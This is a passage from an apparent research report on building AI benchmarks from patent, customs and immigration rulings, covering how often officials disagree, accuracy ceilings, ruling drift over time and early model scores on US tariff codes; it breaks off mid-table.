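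Trademark work has moved faster. Class ACT, a tool that assigns trademark applications to international classes of goods and services, had already analysed 250,000 applications when USPTO published *Head of the class*. Attorneys review its output before it takes effect. But if the attorneys rarely change it, a test that uses the resulting classes as labels will mostly measure agreement with Class ACT.

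The Department of Homeland Security listed 29 AI uses at USCIS in a January 2025 inventory (DHS (2025)). FedScoop reported that one tool tags unlabelled pages in an application so that officers can find evidence faster. According to *What Employers Should Know About USCIS’s Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the immigration services company Alma, the department describes the USCIS systems in a more recent inventory as tools that support decisions rather than make them.

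A supporting tool can still change an outcome. If it mislabels a letter about a scientist's prize, the officer may overlook the letter and deny the petition. Cozen O'Connor's *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications* (2026) blames such systems for a rise in denials and requests for more evidence, although stricter policies could have the same effect. If the AAO corrects the mistake on appeal, AI has affected which cases reach the archive more than it has affected their labels.

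Customs authorities have disclosed less about whether they use AI for rulings. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) describes how CBP makes extensive use of facial recognition and other biometric technology, but these uses are unrelated to tariff codes. A test builder would have to ask CBP whether its commodity specialists use AI to research or draft rulings. Such tools are certainly feasible, since customs staff helped to build Zhang and colleagues' system.

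The safest labels come from the period after a model's training cutoff but before officials began using AI for that type of decision. That period may be ending for patent examination and has largely ended for trademark classes. Agencies could keep later rulings useful by recording whether an official saw an AI suggestion before deciding, and which model produced it.

They could also have a second official decide a sample of cases without the tool. At CBP's usual cost per ruling, 50 repeat classifications would come to about $195,000. Some of the answers would differ even if AI had no influence, because two specialists can disagree. CBP would therefore also need to repeat some rulings made without AI, to learn how often specialists normally disagree.

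## How often officials disagree on the same case

If two CBP commodity specialists separately classified the same electric foot warmer, and one chose 6307.90.98 while the other chose 8516.79, a model's score on that question would depend on which specialist wrote the ruling.

*Label disagreement* occurs when different officials decide the same or materially identical facts differently under the same rules. A clerical error, such as two swapped digits, doesn't count, because the official would correct it once someone pointed it out. Two rulings also don't count if the products differ materially, such as when one warmer has a fabric pocket and the other a rigid plastic tray, or if the tariff changed between the rulings, because both officials may be right.

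Most archives record one decision per case, so researchers can't count disagreements directly. Evidence of disagreement comes from patent examiners who handle similar applications, from inventions and products that several authorities have assessed, and from appeals.

### Patent examiners with similar applications

The USPTO sorts applications by technology and sends them to groups of examiners called art units. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, asked about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors how applications are then assigned to individual examiners. Most supervisors assigned them by the last digit of the application's serial number. That digit is unrelated to the invention's merits, so over many applications the examiners in a unit should get a similar mix. If one examiner still grants far more patents than another, the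 difference probably comes from the examiners rather than the applications.

Lemley and Sampat followed 9,846 applications from January 2001 until the office granted them or the applicants gave up. Examiners with less than two years' experience granted about 66 percent. Within the same art units, examiners with eight or more years' experience granted 11 percentage points more. They also cited fewer earlier patents and were more likely to grant an application without a single rejection.

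The senior examiners don't seem to have had better applications. Theirs were about as long as everyone else's, and the gap remained after Lemley and Sampat controlled for the European Patent Office's decisions on the same inventions. Senior and junior examiners were about equally likely to grant applications that the European office had granted, but senior examiners were more likely to grant those it had rejected. If disagreement is concentrated in doubtful cases like these, an archive full of them will contain more disagreement than an agency's everyday work.

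An 11-point gap in grant rates sets only a minimum for disagreement. Suppose a junior examiner would grant 66 of 100 applications and a senior one would grant 77 of the same 100. They must disagree on at least 11. But if the junior examiner would grant all 23 that the senior one would refuse, they disagree on 57. Even two examiners who both grant 70 percent could disagree on 60 applications out of 100.

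*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) tracked individual examiners as they were promoted, using 1.4 million applications that the patent office finished with between 2002 and 2012. After most promotions, examiners get less time per application. Between grades GS-7 and GS-14, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4 for patent applications on artificial intelligence, and from 19.7 hours to 10.2 for those on simple tools.

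After these promotions, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, rejected fewer applications as obvious and granted more patents. In a later version of the analysis, an examiner's grant rate rose by 19 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, or by 11 points after the researchers accounted for years on the job. They attribute the increase to a lack of time, since an examiner who finds no reason for rejection has to grant the patent. Some promotions also bring less supervision, which could contribute. Either way, the same examiner might refuse an application before a promotion and grant an identical one afterward.

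Tracking individual examiners over time also helps with a weakness in Lemley and Sampat's comparison of junior and senior examiners. If strict examiners tend to quit early, the senior examiners who remain will be more lenient on average, even if no individual examiner becomes more lenient. Frakes and Wasserman found that an individual's grant rate first rises with experience and later falls, so part of the difference between junior and senior examiners may come from who stays.

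Applications are also assigned only approximately at random. Examiners often specialise within their art unit, particularly in biotechnology and chemistry, so two colleagues with different grant rates may examine somewhat different inventions.

Using only experienced patent examiners' decisions might give a test builder more consistent labels for novelty, but not for obviousness. Novelty depends on whether a single earlier document already covers the invention. For obviousness, the examiner has to judge whether a skilled person would have thought of combining or modifying earlier ideas. In *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes*, Schuster (2023) measured random variation between examiners on both questions and found some evidence that it shrinks with experience for novelty and grows for obviousness.

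### The same invention or product at several offices

Companies often apply for patents on one invention in several countries, so different officials decide the same case. *Low-quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covers 408,133 such inventions, from applications filed between 2000 and 2006. At least two of the patent offices of Europe, the United States, Japan, South Korea and China examined each one. For 31.3 percent of the inventions, one office granted a patent and another refused it. The share was 27.7 percent for inventions examined at two offices and 38.8 percent for those examined at all five.

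Lemley and Sampat's smaller sample gives a similar figure. The US and European offices had both decided 2,140 applications in the sample, and they differed on 653, or 30.5 percent. The US office granted 60 percent of the applications that the European office had rejected but refused only 10 percent of those it had granted. A lower American standard explains such one-sided differences better than chance does.

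Differences in standards aren't label disagreement, because the officials are applying different rules. De Rassenfosse and colleagues used a statistical model to separate these differences from mistakes. Leaving out adjustments for features such as the number of claims, an office grants a patent if

c + ε ≥ τ

where c is the invention's merit, τ is the office's standard, and ε is a chance element that includes the examiner's mood and reading of the law. The typical size of ε is 1. On that scale, the researchers estimated standards of 0 for China, 0.90 for the United States, 1.21 for South Korea, 1.84 for Europe and 2.40 for Japan. An invention with a merit of 1.5 would have about a 73 percent chance of a patent in the United States and an 18 percent chance in Japan.

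If four offices grant a patent and Japan refuses it, Japan's high standard can explain the refusal. If Japan grants it and China refuses it, one of them has probably made a mistake. On this reasoning, de Rassenfosse and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the split outcomes to different standards. In the rest, 10.5 percent of all the inventions, an office departed from its own standard.

For the US office, 6.2 percent of decisions conflicted with its own standard, and most of these were mistaken refusals. The true figure is probably higher because the researchers had to infer an invention's merit from at most five decisions, and their model treated every unanimous outcome as correct. If two offices both granted a patent by luck, neither decision counted as a mistake.

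The rate of conflict was higher in a somewhat different sample from the same five offices and years. *Are foreigners treated equally under the TRIPs Agreement?* (de Rassenfosse, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) reports split outcomes for 33 percent of inventions filed at two offices and 59 percent of those filed at all five. (Its background section implies only about a third for all five, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Being local raised an applicant's chance of a patent by 10.5 percentage points across all the inventions and by 22.2 points among those with split outcomes. So some officials may reach different answers because of who is applying, which no patent rule permits.

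EU customs decisions come closer to a true test of label disagreement, because all the national authorities classify goods under the same tariff. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that some EU countries were classifying a kind of LCD monitor as computer equipment while others classified it as a video monitor. Because such conflicts keep arising, the EU has a 90-day procedure for settling them.

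A researcher could estimate how often officials disagree by searching the public database for nearly identical products on which two countries ruled at about the same time. This would probably underestimate disagreement, because EU law requires officials to check the database for existing decisions before issuing a new one, so the second country often knows what the first decided and has reason to follow it.

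### Disagreement on appeal

An appeal decision usually reports both the first official's conclusion and the higher body's. Afsharrad used this to record how far the AAO agreed with the officer in each immigration case.

| AAO's view of the officer's decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fully agreed | 5,678 | 45.9% |
| Partly disagreed | 3,650 | 29.5% |
| Fully disagreed | 1,487 | 12.0% |
| Procedural or not applicable | 1,560 | 12.6% |

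The AAO therefore disagreed with the officer at least in part in 41.5 percent of cases, but it sustained the appeal or sent the case back in only 13.3 percent. In at least 28 percent of cases, it found fault with the officer's decision without doing either. For example, an officer might find that a scientist meets one of the ten criteria for extraordinary ability. The AAO might credit a second and still dismiss the appeal, because the law requires three.

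Disagreement will therefore be more common in a test of the officer's individual findings than in a test of only who won. The dataset records the officer's and the AAO's findings on each criterion separately, so a researcher can count the criteria on which they differ.

Afsharrad also reports "reversal rates" for the offices that issued the denials, from 36.0 percent for Vermont to 54.4 percent for California, but doesn't define a reversal. The rates can't be the shares of appeals that succeeded or went back to the officer, because that share is 13.3 percent overall, and every office would be far above it. The rates fit much better if a reversal means any disagreement, even a partial one.

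The measure of disagreement is also somewhat unreliable. Claude extracted it twice from each decision, and the two results matched only about 90 percent of the time before a stronger model resolved the conflicts. Extraction errors probably don't explain the 18-point gap between California and Vermont, but different caseloads might, because nobody assigned petitions to the two offices at random.

Appeals are an imperfect guide to how often two officers would disagree, partly because the AAO sees the officer's denial and may also see new arguments from the petitioner. Jang and colleagues report that the PTAB affirms the examiner in about 60 percent of appeals, but that figure covers only the refusals that applicants chose to contest.

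### Simulated patent examiners

For *The Patent Lottery*, Jang and colleagues had 14 simulated examiners each decide the same 100 appealed cases, a comparison no patent office runs with its own examiners. The language model Qwen3-235B played all 14. The prompt gave each examiner a score between 0 and 1 for strictness, breadth of reading, willingness to combine earlier inventions, seniority and technical specialisation. There were seven profiles, with two slightly different examiners for each.

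Strictness had the largest effect on the examiners' decisions. With every score at 0.5, the examiners granted the patent or asked for amendments in 41.6 percent of decisions. Raising only strictness, to 0.85, cut this share to 8.0 percent. No other single change moved it by more than 6.4 percentage points.

That result provides little evidence about real examiners. The prompt told strict examiners that rejection serves the public interest when the evidence is ambiguous, so they were bound to reject more. Jang and colleagues accept that the direction of the effect only shows that the model followed its instructions. The size of the effect measures how the model responds to that wording. The seniority result is more interesting because the prompt did not say how seniority should affect decisions. The simulated senior examiners were more favourable to applicants, as real ones are, though Qwen's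 training data may have included published research on this pattern.

In 99 of the 100 cases, at least one simulated examiner agreed with the PTAB, but this test was almost impossible to fail. The two examiners with the "lenient advocate" profile favoured the applicant in all but one of their 200 decisions (99.5 percent), so at least one of them favoured the applicant in every case. Every PTAB decision for the applicant therefore had a match. Two other profiles favoured the applicant only 7 and 8 percent of the time, so nearly every decision against the applicant had a match too. A panel with one examiner who always ruled for the applicant and another who always ruled against would match the PTAB in all 100 cases without reading any of them.

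Jang and colleagues concede that "coverage alone is weak" and give more weight to the finding that disagreements followed the profiles. A better check is whether more examiners sided with the applicant when the applicant deserved to win. On average, 43.4 percent did so when the PTAB had reversed the rejection and 38.7 percent when it had affirmed it, a difference of only 4.7 percentage points. Someone who used the votes to identify disputed cases would conclude that nearly every case was close to an even split.

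The simulated examiners disagreed most about obviousness, at 71 percent of the possible maximum, compared with 37 percent for whether the application described the invention adequately. Real examiners plausibly follow the same pattern, since obviousness requires more judgment. But 90 of the 100 cases involved obviousness, and the researchers chose many of them because the PTAB had disagreed with the examiner.

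### The accuracy ceiling

If officials disagree, even a perfect system will sometimes give a different answer from the one in the archive. The *accuracy ceiling* is the highest expected score any system could achieve given that disagreement. For a test with two outcomes, such as grant and refuse, a researcher can use how often pairs of officials agree to calculate a range that must contain the ceiling.

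Suppose that a share q of the officials who might have decided a case would choose the likelier outcome, so q is at least one half. If two of them decide independently, they both choose the likelier outcome with probability q² and both choose the other one with probability (1 − q)². They therefore agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

For the invention with a 73 percent chance of a US patent, this comes to 61 percent. A system can do no better than choose the likelier outcome, which matches the recorded decision with probability q, here 73 percent. The accuracy ceiling for the whole test is the average of q over its cases.

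A researcher who has pairs of decisions knows the average agreement, A, but not q for each case. A single case's q is never lower than its probability of agreement, because

q − [q² + (1 − q)²] = (2q − 1)(1 − q)

and neither factor on the right can be negative. So the accuracy ceiling is at least A. It equals A if officials are unanimous on some cases and evenly split on all the others.

To find the highest possible ceiling, the researcher sets the probability of agreement in a case to a and solves for q, which gives

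q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

On a graph of q against a, this curve gets flatter as a increases. Spreading a out around its average therefore lowers the average q, and the ceiling is highest when a is the same in every case. Together, the two results are

A ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If A is 0.80, the ceiling lies between 80 and 88.7 percent. It is 80 percent if officials are unanimous on 60 percent of cases and split evenly on the rest, and 88.7 percent if they split 88.7 to 11.3 on every case.

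| Average agreement between two officials | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 70% | 81.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 95% | 97.4% |

Customs cases can have many possible codes rather than two outcomes. The ceiling is still at least the average agreement, A, but its upper limit rises to √A because officials who reject the most popular code may choose many different codes and so rarely agree with each other. If average agreement is 80 percent, the upper limit is 89.4 percent.

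This assumes that the officials decide independently and that the one who made the recorded decision was effectively chosen at random from the same group. If a CBP specialist sees a colleague's ruling before classifying the product again, the two will agree more often, and the researcher will set the ceiling too high.

A system can also score above the ceiling if it can identify who decided the case. Suppose a patent question includes the examiner's name, and the system has learned that this examiner grants nearly every application. It can then predict the decision better than someone who knows only the invention and the law. Answer leakage and contamination can have the same effect. A score well above the ceiling is therefore a reason to check the test for faults.

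Existing studies give only a rough idea of the real ceilings. De Rassenfosse and colleagues estimate that US examiners depart from their office's usual answer in 6.2 percent of cases, which would put the ceiling for similar patent applications at about 94 percent. The ceiling is lower if the estimate misses some mistakes, and lower still for a test made up of close appeals.

The direct way to measure disagreement is to have a second official decide a sample of cases without seeing the first decision. Repeating 50 rulings would cost CBP about $195,000. If 40 of the codes matched, average agreement would be 80 percent, with a margin of error of 11 points, and the ceiling for codes could be anywhere from 69 to 95 percent. Repeating 385 rulings would reduce the margin to 4 points but cost about $1.5 million.

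### Scoring disputed cases

The simplest way to handle a case on which officials disagree is to drop it. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the test loses many of the difficult cases that people want AI to help with. A test builder also needs several opinions on each case to find the disputed ones. If officials would split 70 to 30 on a case, two picked at random will agree 58 percent of the time, so checking each label with one more official would leave over half of such cases in the test.

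For customs codes, accepting several answers is often better. In the audit of HSCodeComp, the expert thought professionals could reasonably disagree about 83 of the products. A test could accept both codes for each of these and still mark thousands of other codes wrong. This method fails when the only outcomes are grant and refuse, because accepting both would make every answer right. It also gives a view held by 5 percent of officials the same credit as one held by 95 percent, unless the test builder sets a minimum level of support.

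In tests with two outcomes, the system can give a probability instead. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, counts a grant as 1 and a refusal as 0, and squares the difference between that number and the system's stated probability of a grant. Lower scores are better. If 70 percent of examiners would grant a particular patent, a system that gives a probability of 70 percent has an expected score of 0.21. The expected score is 0.25 for a probability of 50 percent and 0.30 for 100 percent. The system gets its best expected score by giving the actual probability.

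This method needs only one recorded decision per case and no advance list of disputed cases. With enough cases, the effect of unusually strict or lenient examiners averages out. However, a system can score well by predicting how officials tend to decide, including any mistakes that most of them make. The method is therefore more useful to an applicant who wants to know the chances of getting a patent than to an agency that wants to check whether its examiners are right.

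A test builder could also give more weight to decisions upheld on appeal, since more people have examined them. But appealed cases are usually harder, so the extra weight changes what the test measures. Suppose a model matches 90 percent of 900 unreviewed rulings and 60 percent of 100 appealed ones. Its overall score is 87 percent, but it falls to 82.5 percent if each appealed case counts three times.

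Using the appeal to correct the label makes more sense. When a court overturns an agency's answer, as it did with Mead's day planners, the test builder can replace the old answer with the court's and count the case once. Reporting scores separately for appealed and unreviewed cases shows how the model handles each, so nobody has to decide how many ordinary rulings one appeal should count as.

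## How rulings change over time

In February 2000 the US Customs Service classified a display for mobile phones under heading 8531, as signalling apparatus. In November 2001 it decided that the same display was a phone part and moved it to heading 8529. A revision of the Harmonized System moved phones and their parts to heading 8517 in 2007, and another gave display modules their own heading, 8524, in 2022. The same display could therefore have fallen under four headings in 22 years.

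*Ruling drift* is a change over time in how officials would rule on the same facts. It differs from label disagreement, in which officials reach different answers under the same rules. A test that ignores drift can mark a model wrong for giving the current correct answer, or right for giving an outdated one.

### Facts, rules and practice

Dou and colleagues write a decision made at time t as

D_t = E_t(F, R_t)

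F is the facts, R_t is the set of rules and policies in force at time t, and E_t is how officials reach an outcome from the facts and rules. If F stays the same, the decision can change only if R_t or E_t changes.

R changes when a legislature or an international body rewrites the text, or when a court or agency adopts a new binding interpretation of unchanged text. The *rule version* is the text and binding interpretation in force on a given date, and a researcher can usually look it up. A change in E is harder to find, because officials can become stricter or more lenient without publishing anything.

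### A new heading for displays

Before 2022, the classification of a display module often depended on the machine it would go into. The World Customs Organization's *Amendments to the HS Nomenclature* explains that the new heading, 8524, removes the need to identify the final use. The change was one of 351 sets of amendments that took effect together. A legal note, which CBP quotes in *Ruling request concerning the tariff classification of an LCD module*, gives heading 8524 priority over every other heading but excludes modules that convert video signals or have taken on the character of other goods. A bare phone screen therefore moved from 8517 to 8524, but a screen already joined to the phone's battery and cameras might still count as a phone part.

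India's customs authority described the same change for television panels in a circular reposted by TaxGuru. The circular classified open cells, which are unfinished panels, under heading 8529 until 31 December 2021 and under heading 8524 from 1 January 2022.

One of the doubtful labels that Zhang and colleagues found in HSCodeComp was for the screen of a Xiaomi Redmi K40 phone. The experts had given it the code 8517.79, for phone parts. The researchers' system chose 8524.92, and the auditors thought the new 2022 heading supported that choice. The experts were using the 2022 numbering, since 8517.79 did not exist before then, but they apparently overlooked the new heading.

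### New interpretations of the same text

The statute that lets the US government waive the job-offer requirement "in the national interest" does not define the phrase. From 1998 the immigration authorities used a test from a case about the New York State Department of Transportation. The petitioner's field had to have substantial merit, the benefit had to be national in scope, and the petitioner had to show that the national interest would suffer if an employer first had to look for a qualified US worker. In December 2016 the AAO replaced this test in *Matter of Dhanasar*. A petitioner now has to propose work of substantial merit and national importance, be well positioned to carry it out, and show that a waiver would benefit the country on balance.

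An engineer who had raised money to start a flood-sensor company could have lost a petition in 2015 and won with the same one in 2017, although Congress had not changed the statute. Under the older test, the engineer had to explain why an employer shouldn't look for an American with the same minimum qualifications, which was awkward for someone who planned to be self-employed. Under *Dhanasar*, the funding and the business plan are direct evidence that the engineer is well positioned.

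Afsharrad's collection contains 1,280 decisions under the older test and 3,484 under *Dhanasar*, with almost no overlap in time. About 27 percent of them apply a test that officers no longer use. The share whose outcomes would change under *Dhanasar* is probably smaller, because a petitioner with very little evidence would fail both tests.

A similar change happened in patent law in 2025. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, the applicant claimed a way to train a machine-learning model on new tasks without losing its performance on earlier ones. A Patent Trial and Appeal Board panel had found that the claims covered an abstract idea, which nobody can patent. In September 2025, a review panel that included the patent office's director, John Squires, overturned this finding because the claims improved how the model itself worked. The office made the decision binding on its examiners and judges that November.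 The section of the patent statute on eligible inventions did not change.

The review panel left a separate rejection for obviousness in place, so the applicant still had no patent. The answer to whether the invention was eligible reversed in September 2025, but a test based only on whether the rejection survived would show no drift.

### Changes in practice

Patent allowance rates suggest that officials can apply much the same rules very differently over time. The US patent office allowed roughly 70 percent of the applications it decided in 2000 but fewer than half by 2009. If the applications were equally good in both years, more than 20 in every 100 would have been allowed in 2000 but not in 2009.

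During those years the office expanded a programme in which a second reviewer checked some applications before they became patents. Examiners therefore faced an extra check only when they approved an application. After 2009 the office's new leadership told examiners that rejecting applications was not the same as doing good work, and the allowance rate recovered.

Part of the fall had other causes. In 2007 the Supreme Court made it easier to reject an invention as obvious, which changed R as well as E. However, the allowance rate had already fallen to about 55 percent by 2006. Applicants may also have filed weaker applications, which would change F. A researcher could partly control for this by comparing applications that the European office had treated alike, but that office's practice may have changed too.

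### How agencies withdraw rulings

Section 1625(c) of title 19 of the US Code sets out the procedure CBP must follow when it proposes to revoke or modify a ruling that has been in effect for at least 60 days, other than to correct a clerical error (Pellegrini quotes the opening of the provision in *Revocation and Modification of Rulings and Treatments*). The provision also covers changes in "treatment", meaning the way customs officers have been handling an importer's goods. An importer can therefore be entitled to notice of a change in practice even if the archive contains no ruling on its goods.

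*Customs Administrative Ruling Process* calls the timetable for revoking a ruling the "1625 clock". CBP publishes its proposal in the Customs Bulletin and gives the public at least 30 days to comment. It is then supposed to publish a final decision within another 30 days, and the decision takes effect 60 days after that. The statute sets this procedure but does not specify the circumstances in which CBP should revoke a ruling.

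CBP's *Organic Electro-Luminescent Display Module; Revocation of NY F82153* (2001) moved the phone display to heading 8529. Customs published its proposal on 3 October and received no comments. The final letter is dated 16 November, so it could not take effect before mid-January 2002. Until then, importers were still subject to the old classification.

CBP can also miss its 30-day deadline for publishing a final decision after the comment period closes. In a 2013 case before the U.S. Court of International Trade, a company sued 70 days after the close because CBP had not published its decision. The court ordered a fast schedule on 7 August, and CBP promised to publish in early October. The final decision therefore came at least four months after the comment period ended.

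CROSS links a ruling to any letter that CBP identifies as modifying or revoking it, but CBP may overlook other affected rulings. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), holders of affected rulings that CBP's notice did not identify are asked to tell CBP. If nobody does, the old ruling may stay in the archive without a warning.

EU decisions can lose their validity in several ways, and a test builder needs to know which one applies. According to the European Commission, an authority annuls a decision from its start date if the applicant supplied inaccurate or incomplete information, so the facts in the database are unreliable. A decision ceases to be valid if the tariff text changes or the Commission adopts a measure that classifies the goods. The authority revokes it if a court judgment, a WCO opinion or a revised explanatory note makes it incompatible with the accepted interpretation.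 A decision that simply expires after three years may still be correct, so discarding every invalid decision would remove many good labels.

Neither CBP nor the Commission offers a readily available count of revocations per year. A researcher could compile one for the United States from the notices in the weekly Customs Bulletin, but it would miss many of the rulings that no longer apply. If CBP revoked 100 rulings a year, it would revoke 2,000 in 20 years, or 1 percent of an archive of 200,000. A tariff revision could make more rulings than that obsolete in a day without CBP revoking any of them.

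### What a scraper does with old codes

To build ATLAS, Yuvraj and Devarakonda scraped CROSS and matched each ruling to a ten-digit code on the official US tariff website, which they accessed in September 2025. They mention "filtering and cleaning" but don't describe checking whether rulings had been revoked or which version of the tariff CBP had applied.

Changes to tariff codes can cause old rulings to be left out of a dataset. Suppose that in 2018 CBP classified a phone antenna under subheading 8517.70. The 2022 revision replaced that subheading with 8517.71 and 8517.79, so the old code has no match on the current website. A scraper that requires a match would silently drop the ruling, even though the antenna is still a phone part and only its number has changed.

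The other is a real ruling, CBP's *Hosiden America Corporation; Mobile Telephone Liquid Crystal Display Indicator Panel Modules* (1994), which put LCD modules for phones in subheading 8531.20. That subheading still exists, so the match succeeds. But heading 8524 now takes priority for display modules, so 8531.20 is very likely the wrong answer under today's tariff. TariffLens, a commercial site that republishes rulings, still marks this one "active". The scraper would keep this ruling and discard the first one, even though the first one's logic still holds.

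The ATLAS questions ask for a product's US code without giving a date, so they don't indicate whether the official answer comes from the 1994 tariff or the 2025 one. A general-purpose model that applies the current tariff would lose a point on the LCD modules. The researchers' own model, trained on other rulings from the same archive, may have learned the outdated code and gained a point. Yuvraj and Devarakonda do not report how many rulings the matching removed or how many of the rulings they kept predate the relevant revisions.

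### Limiting the dates

The simplest way to reduce drift is to use rulings from a short period, as Dou and colleagues did with their AAO cases, but this leaves a smaller sample. Even their 2022–2025 window isn't perfectly stable, since USCIS revised its guidance on national interest waivers in January 2022 and again in January 2025.

The natural window for customs rulings at the six-digit level is the period between two revisions of the Harmonized System. The next revision takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to the World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*. At CBP's current rate of requests, the six years from 2022 to 2028 will produce about 12,000 published rulings if half of the requests result in one. The digits that each country adds to the six-digit code can change more often.

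A ruling can also apply an older tariff than its date suggests. CBP's *Application for Further Review of Protest No. 270419102130* (2023) classified LCD modules for car dashboards in 9013.80.90. CBP signed it on 29 December 2023, almost two years after heading 8524 took effect, but did not consider that heading because the dispute concerned earlier imports and CBP applied the 2017 tariff. A researcher who kept only rulings dated after January 2022 would include this one, even though its answer is wrong under today's tariff. Whoever builds the test set therefore has to record the tariff version stated in each ruling as well as its date.

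### Supplying the rule version

A test builder can keep older cases by giving the model the rules the official applied. *NitiBench+* (2026) measured how much this matters for Thai court rulings. The researchers gave 13 models the sections of law the court had cited, once in their current version and once as they stood at the time. The table shows how often the models agreed with the court, followed by the average score for the answers that agreed.

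| Change in the law since the case | Agreement, text in force | Agreement, current text | Score, text in force | Score, current text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 61.2% | 60.9% | 5.06 | 5.07 |
| Amended | 59.2% | 57.6% | 5.12 | 4.83 |
| Repealed | 58.4% | 53.9% | 4.83 | 3.88 |

Using the correct version of the law raised agreement with the court by 4.5 percentage points for repealed laws but only 1.6 points for amended laws. For repealed laws, the reasoning in the answers that agreed with the court improved much more than the agreement rate did. A test that graded only the outcome would miss most of the damage from using the wrong version, because a model can still reach the court's verdict with it.

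The drop in scores came entirely from amendments that changed the rule. Of 759 questions that depended on amended sections, 331 involved amendments that changed only the wording, and using the current text did not lower the models' scores on these. On the other 428, it lowered scores by an average of about 0.44 points. Even small edits reduced the score if they changed the rule. Software that flags an old ruling whenever the text has changed would therefore raise many false alarms.

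Leaving the model to find the right version of a law is riskier than having software select it. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested five models on 312 questions about German statutes. Without help, the models did badly on laws amended after their training cutoffs. Web search gave unstable results and often led them to apply newer provisions to older events. The models did much better when software identified the date of the facts and filtered out provisions not in force on that date. *LexKairos* (2026) tests version selection separately by giving a model a statute's name and a date and asking which version applied.

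Models can also rely on an old rule long after a new one has entered their training data. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI systems on Indian contract law, which Parliament amended in 2018 to make courts more willing to order people to carry out their contracts. On this topic, ChatGPT scored 70 percent, Perplexity 60 percent and Meta AI 50 percent, compared with 80 to 100 percent on basic topics. The researchers suspect that the large body of older cases outweighed the amendment. But the test included only ten questions on the newer law, and they may have been harder for other reasons.

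The main drawback of supplying the rules is the work of assembling them. AAO decisions usually quote the law they apply, but for a customs test, the tester has to gather the old tariff, its notes and any binding court decisions, such as the one that defined "diary" in the dispute over Mead's day planners.

### Relabelling old rulings

A builder who wants to test a model on today's rules can instead update the answers to the old cases. The WCO publishes tables that link the codes in one edition to those in the next. When an old code has exactly one successor, a program can replace it.

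The phone display shows how this fails. In the tables by the World Customs Organization (2020), the row for 8517.70 lists only 8517.71 and 8517.79. A separate row covers heading 8524, which takes goods from applicable subheadings in 81 named headings, including 85.17. A program that looked up only the first row would give the display 8517.79, the same doubtful code the display has in HSCodeComp. To avoid this error, a specialist would have to read the description of every old product that might contain a display.

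The next revision will create more of this work. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *classification changes accepted for implementation in 2028* counts 428 new subheadings and 172 that will be removed. For a few provisions in the 2022 revision, countries disagreed about which old codes correspond to the new ones, so the World Customs Organization's *Correlation Tables HS 2022* lists every link that several countries supported and leaves each country to publish its own choice.

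At CBP's usual cost per ruling, reclassifying 1,000 products would cost about $3.9 million. A test builder could hire private specialists for less, but their answers would be expert labels rather than authority labels. If the test is meant to measure rule application, supplying the old rules is usually better because it keeps the official answer. Relabelling makes more sense for an importer who wants to know how a tool will perform on next month's shipments.

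### Using drift as a test

Rule changes can also help show whether a model is applying the rule it is given. The researcher gives the model the same facts twice, once with the old rule and once with the new one, and checks whether the answer changes when it should. For a bare phone screen, the answer should be 8517.70 under the 2017 tariff and a code in heading 8524 under the 2022 tariff.

A model that ignored the supplied rule and answered from memory would give the same code both times. It could get half of the individual answers right but none of the pairs, so the researcher should give credit only when both answers are correct. The test also needs pairs in which the rule changes but the answer should not. Otherwise a model could do well by changing its answer whenever the rule text changed.

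*Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) explains why testing whether a model follows a rule requires changing the rule as well as the facts. The model in the study was trained on pairs of situations that differed in one condition, such as whether an amount crossed a threshold. Training raised the share of pairs in which it answered both situations correctly from 30 percent to 98.7 percent. But the model might have learned a general pattern about thresholds without using the stated rule. The paper describes the decisive control as a test that keeps the facts fixed and changes, deletes or shuffles the rule, but this test had not yet been run.

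Other studies have run parts of such a test. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) describes LawShift, a test based on successive versions of China's criminal code, in which leading models tended to fall back on the older law. *NitiBench+* used real court rulings and two real versions of the law, but it compared the model's answers under both versions with the court's original verdict. It therefore measured the harm done by the wrong text rather than whether a model could reach a new correct answer.

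*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026) comes closest to a paired test on agency decisions. It gives the model the facts of real environmental enforcement cases, once with the original provision and once with an altered one, which may or may not change the correct penalty. But GPT-5.5 wrote the altered provisions, so no official decision exists to confirm the correct penalty under them.

No one appears to have used a ruling archive to test AI on two historical versions of a rule, with an official answer under each. Afsharrad suggests studying whether models confuse the two national-interest tests but reports no results. One obstacle is that the AAO did not decide the same petitions under both tests. Its older decisions also record the facts that mattered under the older test and may omit the business plan or funding that *Dhanasar* makes relevant, so a specialist re-deciding them from the published text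 would sometimes have to guess.

CBP's revocation letters, such as the 2001 letter on the phone display, offer a better starting point because each describes one product and usually gives both the old answer and the new one. But CBP often revokes a ruling because it thinks the original answer was always wrong, and a model that applied the old rules correctly should not reproduce that mistake. Only revocations that follow a new court decision or a change in the tariff would provide suitable pairs of old and new answers.

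The 2028 revision will allow customs authorities to create such pairs deliberately. CBP could choose 200 products near the new subheadings, have its specialists classify each under both tariffs, and publish the two codes with the reasons. The 400 classifications would cost nearly $1.6 million at CBP's usual cost for each, but the actual total should be lower because specialists would need to establish the facts about each product only once.

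## How closely AI systems have matched official rulings

In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave CBP's exact ten-digit code for 50 of the 200 customs rulings in the ATLAS test. For another 61, it got the first six digits right but not the last four, which are specific to the United States. Published scores like these come from models released between 2023 and the first half of 2026. Developers have since released stronger ones, so the scores show only how those earlier models did on the questions they were given.

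### Customs codes, digit by digit

Yuvraj and Devarakonda compared GPT-5 with four other general-purpose models and with their own ATLAS model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained on past rulings. The last column below shows how often a model completed the code correctly once it had the first six digits.

| Model | First six digits | All ten digits | Ten right, if six were right |
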